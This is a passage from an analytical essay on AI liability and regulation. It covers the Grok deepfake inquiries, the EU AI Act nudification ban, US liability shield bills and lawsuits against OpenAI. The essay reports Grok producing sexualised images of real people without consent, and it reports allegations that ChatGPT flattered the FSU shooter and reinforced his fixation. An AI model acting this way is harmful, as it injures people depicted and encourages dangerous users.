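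The companies also argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that users make the images for personal and artistic purposes, which Canada's privacy law for businesses doesn't cover. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Someone could agree with the companies about blame and still find the commissioner's argument about safeguards stronger.

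Musk has accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). The concern behind this is reasonable, because a block on editing people into swimwear also stops a cartoonist from mocking a politician and a woman from changing her own holiday photo. A company could allow these edits if it could check that the person shown had consented, but X and xAI don't check, and the commissioner accepted that doing so might be impractical on a service like X. They therefore have to choose between blocking too much and blocking too little. Blocking too much seems better, because a cartoonist can mock a politician in other ways, while a girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her can't make them forget it.

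### Where the inquiries stand

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found on 11 June 2026 that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The commissioner asked them to suspend the image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but promised quarterly evidence of how well the safeguards work and an update within six months on how they assess new products. That update is due this month. At the time of the report, the commissioner considered the matter unresolved. The office cannot order changes or impose fines, according to Reuters' *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes* (2026).

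Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and was still running when Ofcom posted an update on 14 October. By then Ofcom had set aside the parts about protecting children from harmful content, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom is concentrating on whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It plans another update this year. If it finds grounds for a case, it must publish provisional findings and let X respond, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027.

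The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A fine could reach 6% of X's annual revenue. The investigation was still open in early December.

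None of these inquiries has yet led to a fine for the companies. But Clubic reports that SpaceX, which has owned both companies since February, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public.

### The EU ban on nudification

The EU also amended its AI Act in July 2026 to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December and, under the regulation, covers three groups.

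| Who | What the ban forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of tools made for the purpose | Putting the tool on the market or into service | An app that exists to undress people in photos |
| Providers of other tools | Doing the same with a system that foreseeably and repeatedly makes such material without major technical changes, if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards | An image editor that undresses anyone on request |
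| Organisations and professionals that use AI | Using any AI system in order to make such material | A website that makes fake nudes of actors for its subscribers |

The rule for ordinary image tools matters most for Grok, and it counters much of xAI's defence. Safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round them, so a provider can't excuse a failure just by calling its users adversarial. It must also correct misuse that it observes or people report. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Competitors' products can therefore help set the standard, and a regulator could use evidence such as Reuters' finding that three of them refused similar requests.

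The rule for users applies only to "deployers", a term the EU AI Act's *Article 5* defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Most of the people who typed requests to @Grok would fall outside it, but they may still be committing a crime under national law, which the ban leaves in place. Leaving these users to national law is sensible because police and courts already deal with individuals, while few criminal laws require a developer to test an image editor before launch.

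The ban's definition of an intimate image is also narrow. The image must realistically show a person's exposed genitals, buttocks, female breasts or a similar part, or show the person in sexually explicit activity. An image of a woman in a bikini she never wore doesn't count, and AI Forensics' "minimal attire" category presumably included many of these. Even if the ban had applied a year earlier, Grok could have made some of its most notorious pictures of adults without breaking it. Pictures of children come under the EU's separate definition of child sexual abuse material.

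Lawmakers drew these limits partly to protect free expression. Cartoonish pictures are exempt, as are medical images and virtual fitting rooms if they expose nothing intimate or the person consents. A company may sell a tool for making nudes of real people if it can reliably collect and prove their consent. Authorities and safety testers can lawfully generate abuse material in some circumstances, for example to check whether a system complies.

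For open-weight models, whether the developer is in breach depends largely on the words "without major technical changes". A developer whose released model undresses people as soon as someone downloads it could be in breach. If somebody else has to retrain it first, the original developer probably isn't, but whoever offers the retrained version as a nudification tool is. Under the regulation, the corrections expected of a developer also depend on how it released the model. The ban may drive such tools off app stores and hosting sites, but it will not remove software already on people's computers.

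According to ComplexDiscovery, breaches carry the AI Act's highest penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission, rather than a national regulator, will enforce the ban against AI systems built into very large platforms such as X.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Digital Services Act might have been enough for X, because it already required the platform to assess the risks of a feature like the edit button. It does much less about a nudification app that isn't part of any large platform. Britain has a similar gap: Ofcom (2026) acknowledged in February that its powers over AI chatbots are limited. The new EU ban covers standalone nudification apps, but the Commission has been investigating Grok under the existing Act for more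 than ten months, and X users made most of the known images in under two weeks.

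## Who pays for harm, and what developers then build

A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, and the government keeps the money. In a lawsuit, a victim asks a court to make the company pay for the harm. Developers who expect to lose such lawsuits have a reason to prevent misuse, so the safeguards they build depend partly on whether courts blame the user or the product.

### What a victim has to prove

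In the United States, victims usually rely on negligence or product liability. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care and caused the harm by failing to do so. Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Makers also have to plan for foreseeable misuse, the ways people predictably use a product wrongly. People stand on chairs, for example, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design cars for crashes because crashing is not what cars are for. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1968 because it is predictable that some cars will crash.

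These rules fit deliberate crime less well. Courts often hold that a criminal's choice breaks the causal link between maker and victim, unless the maker had good reason to expect the crime. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, says it is well established that companies are not liable for what third parties do with legally marketed products. But a chatbot's answer depends on both its design and the user's words, so Tran expects more disputes about whether the design or the user was at fault.

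The legal claim a victim chooses can also favour one safeguard over another.

| Claim | What the victim argues | Safeguards it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A reasonable company would have built a safer version | Refusals, filters and capability removal |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of a danger and did not tell the people at risk | Warnings, disclaimers and perhaps reports to police |
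| Negligent entrustment | The company supplied something dangerous to a person it should have known would misuse it, like someone who lends a car to a drunk friend | Identity checks, monitoring and bans |

### Making the cheapest preventer pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame.

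Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters using a chatbot cost their victims $20 million a year. A filter would cost the developer $5 million a year and cut the losses to $8 million. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Leaving out the filter would be careless under this test, because it would prevent $12 million of harm for $5 million. Whether the developer builds the filter depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

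| Share of the harm the developer pays for | Its yearly cost without the filter | Its yearly cost with the filter | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because of a liability shield | $0 | $5 million | No filter |
| All | $20 million | $13 million | Filter |
| 40% | $8 million | $8.2 million | No filter |

A shielded developer might still build the filter to protect its reputation or satisfy a regulator, but lawsuits would give it no reason to. Making the fraudsters pay instead would achieve little, because many are abroad or have spent the money. If courts recovered 5% of the losses from them, the victims would still bear $19 million.

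The last row shows a problem with dividing fault. Building the filter saves the developer money only if the developer pays for more than 5/12 (about 42%) of the harm. If jurors assign 60% of the fault to the fraudster, which they might consider fair, the developer has no financial reason to build a filter that is well worth its cost. The same thing happens if the developer is fully liable but only 40% of victims sue. Some states let a victim collect full damages from any one party at fault, which solves the problem of divided fault but can make a slightly careless company pay for almost all of the harm a criminal caused.

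The developer also isn't always the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. If banks could stop the same frauds for $1 million by holding first payments to unknown accounts, then by Calabresi's argument, the banks should pay. A court hearing one victim's case against one company can't easily compare all these costs, which is a reason for legislators to set some of the rules.

### Proposals in Washington and the states

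On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that recommends barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to the PLCAA, the federal law that protects gun makers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. Cooper and colleagues call the framework a "wish list" because it contains no legal text, and it binds nobody unless Congress acts. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

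Even a shield that let states set design rules could change which rules they write. Tran's example is California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users in crisis. That law would probably survive the shield, because a company without a procedure breaks the law whatever its users do. A law requiring developers to keep monitoring use and adapt their safeguards would be easier to attack as punishing developers for what users do, so states might avoid passing one. That would be a serious loss, because people who misuse AI also adapt their methods.

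OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability when AI causes death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would cover cases where a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, but the bill has no means of enforcing the plan. OpenAI said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

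Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261. That bill would require developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, and would set up a system for reporting incidents. It would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In April both bills were before the legislature, and experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

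The threshold in SB 3444 is hard to defend. A careless developer could be sued if its model helped to injure 99 people, but would be shielded if it helped to injure 100. The shield might make sense for damages that exceed everything a company owns, since the threat of liability adds little beyond that point. But OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May and could presumably pay for a $1 billion disaster. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't affect its liability for highly dangerous activities, whereas under SB 3444 a victim would have to prove intent or recklessness.

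The US Senate considered a duty of care for AI developers in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of these risks.

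The negotiators had published no text by 14 September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it was unclear whether victims could sue under the new duty. The duty would also do nothing about fraud letters or nudification, because neither is a catastrophic risk. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Some Democrats want to go further, and one in the House has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

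Colorado divides fault between the developer of an AI system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. Its law, which covers discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending rather than crime, replaced an earlier version in May 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. Dividing fault makes sense when both companies can prevent the harm, as when a developer sells a biased hiring tool and an employer ignores signs of the bias. But each company pays for only part of the harm, so either might skip a precaution that would be worth its cost, as in the 40% example.

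### The Florida State University lawsuits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty. State authorities later said that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about weapons and about when and where to attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026.

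Joshi's claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot flattered Ikner, reinforced his beliefs and never flagged the conversations for human review. Joshi's lawyers say OpenAI could have used stronger filters, trained the model to flatter less, and had human moderators decide whether to call the police. The lawsuit treats ChatGPT as a defective product, but some of the safeguards the lawyers propose are directed at the user.

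OpenAI told Martin that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. It has asked the court to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

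If a few minutes of searching public sources would have produced the same facts, ChatGPT's answers may have added little harm. But this doesn't address the allegation that months of agreement from ChatGPT strengthened Ikner's fixation, which a search engine would not have done. Joshi still has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause of the shooting, which may be the hardest part of the case because nobody can observe what Ikner would have done without it.

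OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge case, where its staff had reviewed the shooter's account. But if courts accepted this argument too readily, a developer could protect itself by monitoring less. Under negligence law, courts can avoid this by considering what a reasonable company would have noticed, as well as what OpenAI did notice.

Reese Gourley, a survivor of the FSU shooting, filed a separate federal lawsuit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April and has also sued. The attorney general's lawsuit asks a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according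 to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

By early December, OpenAI faced at least 76 lawsuits over harm to people, assuming no case appears in more than one of these groups: 41 over Tumbler Ridge, 33 in the coordinated San Francisco proceedings, and at least two from Florida State victims.

### Arguments for a shield

Defenders of shields worry that liability could be open-ended. More than a billion people use chatbots, and a developer that paid for every harm might withdraw a product that does far more good than damage. Suppose the chatbot in the example is worth $100 million a year to its users but earns the developer only $10 million. Under full liability, the developer would pay $5 million for the filter and $8 million for the remaining harm, so it would close the service. This is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse, but it doesn't justify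 a blanket shield. Under negligence law, a developer that built the filter would normally have taken reasonable care and would not owe the $8 million. It would keep $5 million after paying for the filter and stay open.

The victims would then have to bear the $8 million. In 1986 Congress faced a similar problem with vaccines, whose makers were threatening to leave the market. It limited lawsuits and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. A similar fund could help victims of AI fraud, but unless developers had to pay more when their products did more harm, it wouldn't encourage them to build filters.

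Howard argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool, such as a calculator or web browser, can't foresee every use. The law already takes this into account, because it covers only foreseeable misuse and weighs a safer design against what honest users would lose. A court is unlikely to find a calculator defective because an embezzler used it. But a developer that has seen thousands of people use its chatbot for fraud can't claim that the next fraud was unforeseeable.

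Open-weight developers have the best case for protection from liability. A university group that gives a model away earns nothing from it and can't control how people use it. If a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model to commit a crime, a large claim could bankrupt the group, and others might stop publishing their models. But that lack of control also makes precautions before release more important. A fair rule could protect developers from claims about versions that other people have altered, provided the developers took reasonable steps before release. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, those steps could include filtering the training data, which added little to the cost of training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

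Like SB 3444, this would be a conditional shield, but its condition would be much more useful. Publishing a plan costs almost nothing and prevents no harm unless the developer follows it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped lawmakers draft stricter liability bills, told Munis that SB 3444 offers near-total protection for "a very weak requirement".

### Whether lawsuits change products

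After victims or governments sued, several companies changed what their products did or who could use them, which goes further than adding a disclaimer. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for teenagers after families sued it, OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and Glock redesigned its pistols while several governments were suing.

The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused these changes, because the companies were under other pressure too. California's governor signed SB 243 about two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban. By February 2026, when it was answering to a Canadian minister, OpenAI had already changed its criteria for reporting users to the police. The first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits came two months later. Lawsuits probably speed up changes that publicity and regulators also encourage, but no study separates their effects.

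Lawsuits can also reveal information that other companies and regulators can use. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a dispute over evidence has led a judge to order the release of the shooter's chat logs. A broad liability shield would end many cases before documents are exchanged. Under SB 3444, victims might have to show recklessness without seeing the internal emails that would prove it.

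So far, few courts have ruled on whether a chatbot's design is defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who killed himself argued that the chatbot was a defective product. The judge only allowed the claim to proceed, and the parties settled in January 2026 without a trial. Tran therefore goes too far in writing that the court resolved the question cleanly as a design defect. Settlements compensate families, but other developers can't learn from them which safeguards would have been enough.

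Disclaimers have already helped a developer win in court. After ChatGPT falsely connected a radio host with embezzlement, the host sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Tran, OpenAI argued that nobody could reasonably have taken the answer as fact. A Georgia judge agreed in 2025, partly because ChatGPT warns users that it can make mistakes. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case also relies on its written terms. A lawyer advising developers would reasonably conclude from both cases that more warnings and stricter terms are cheap protection against lawsuits, whether or not they make anyone safer.

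Warnings help somewhat against careless use, because a user who reads one may check the answer. They do nothing against deliberate misuse, partly because the fraudster's victim never sees them. US product law generally expects a maker to adopt a reasonable safer design rather than just warn about a danger it could have removed. If judges apply that rule to chatbots, developers will have to show what their filters and monitoring prevented.
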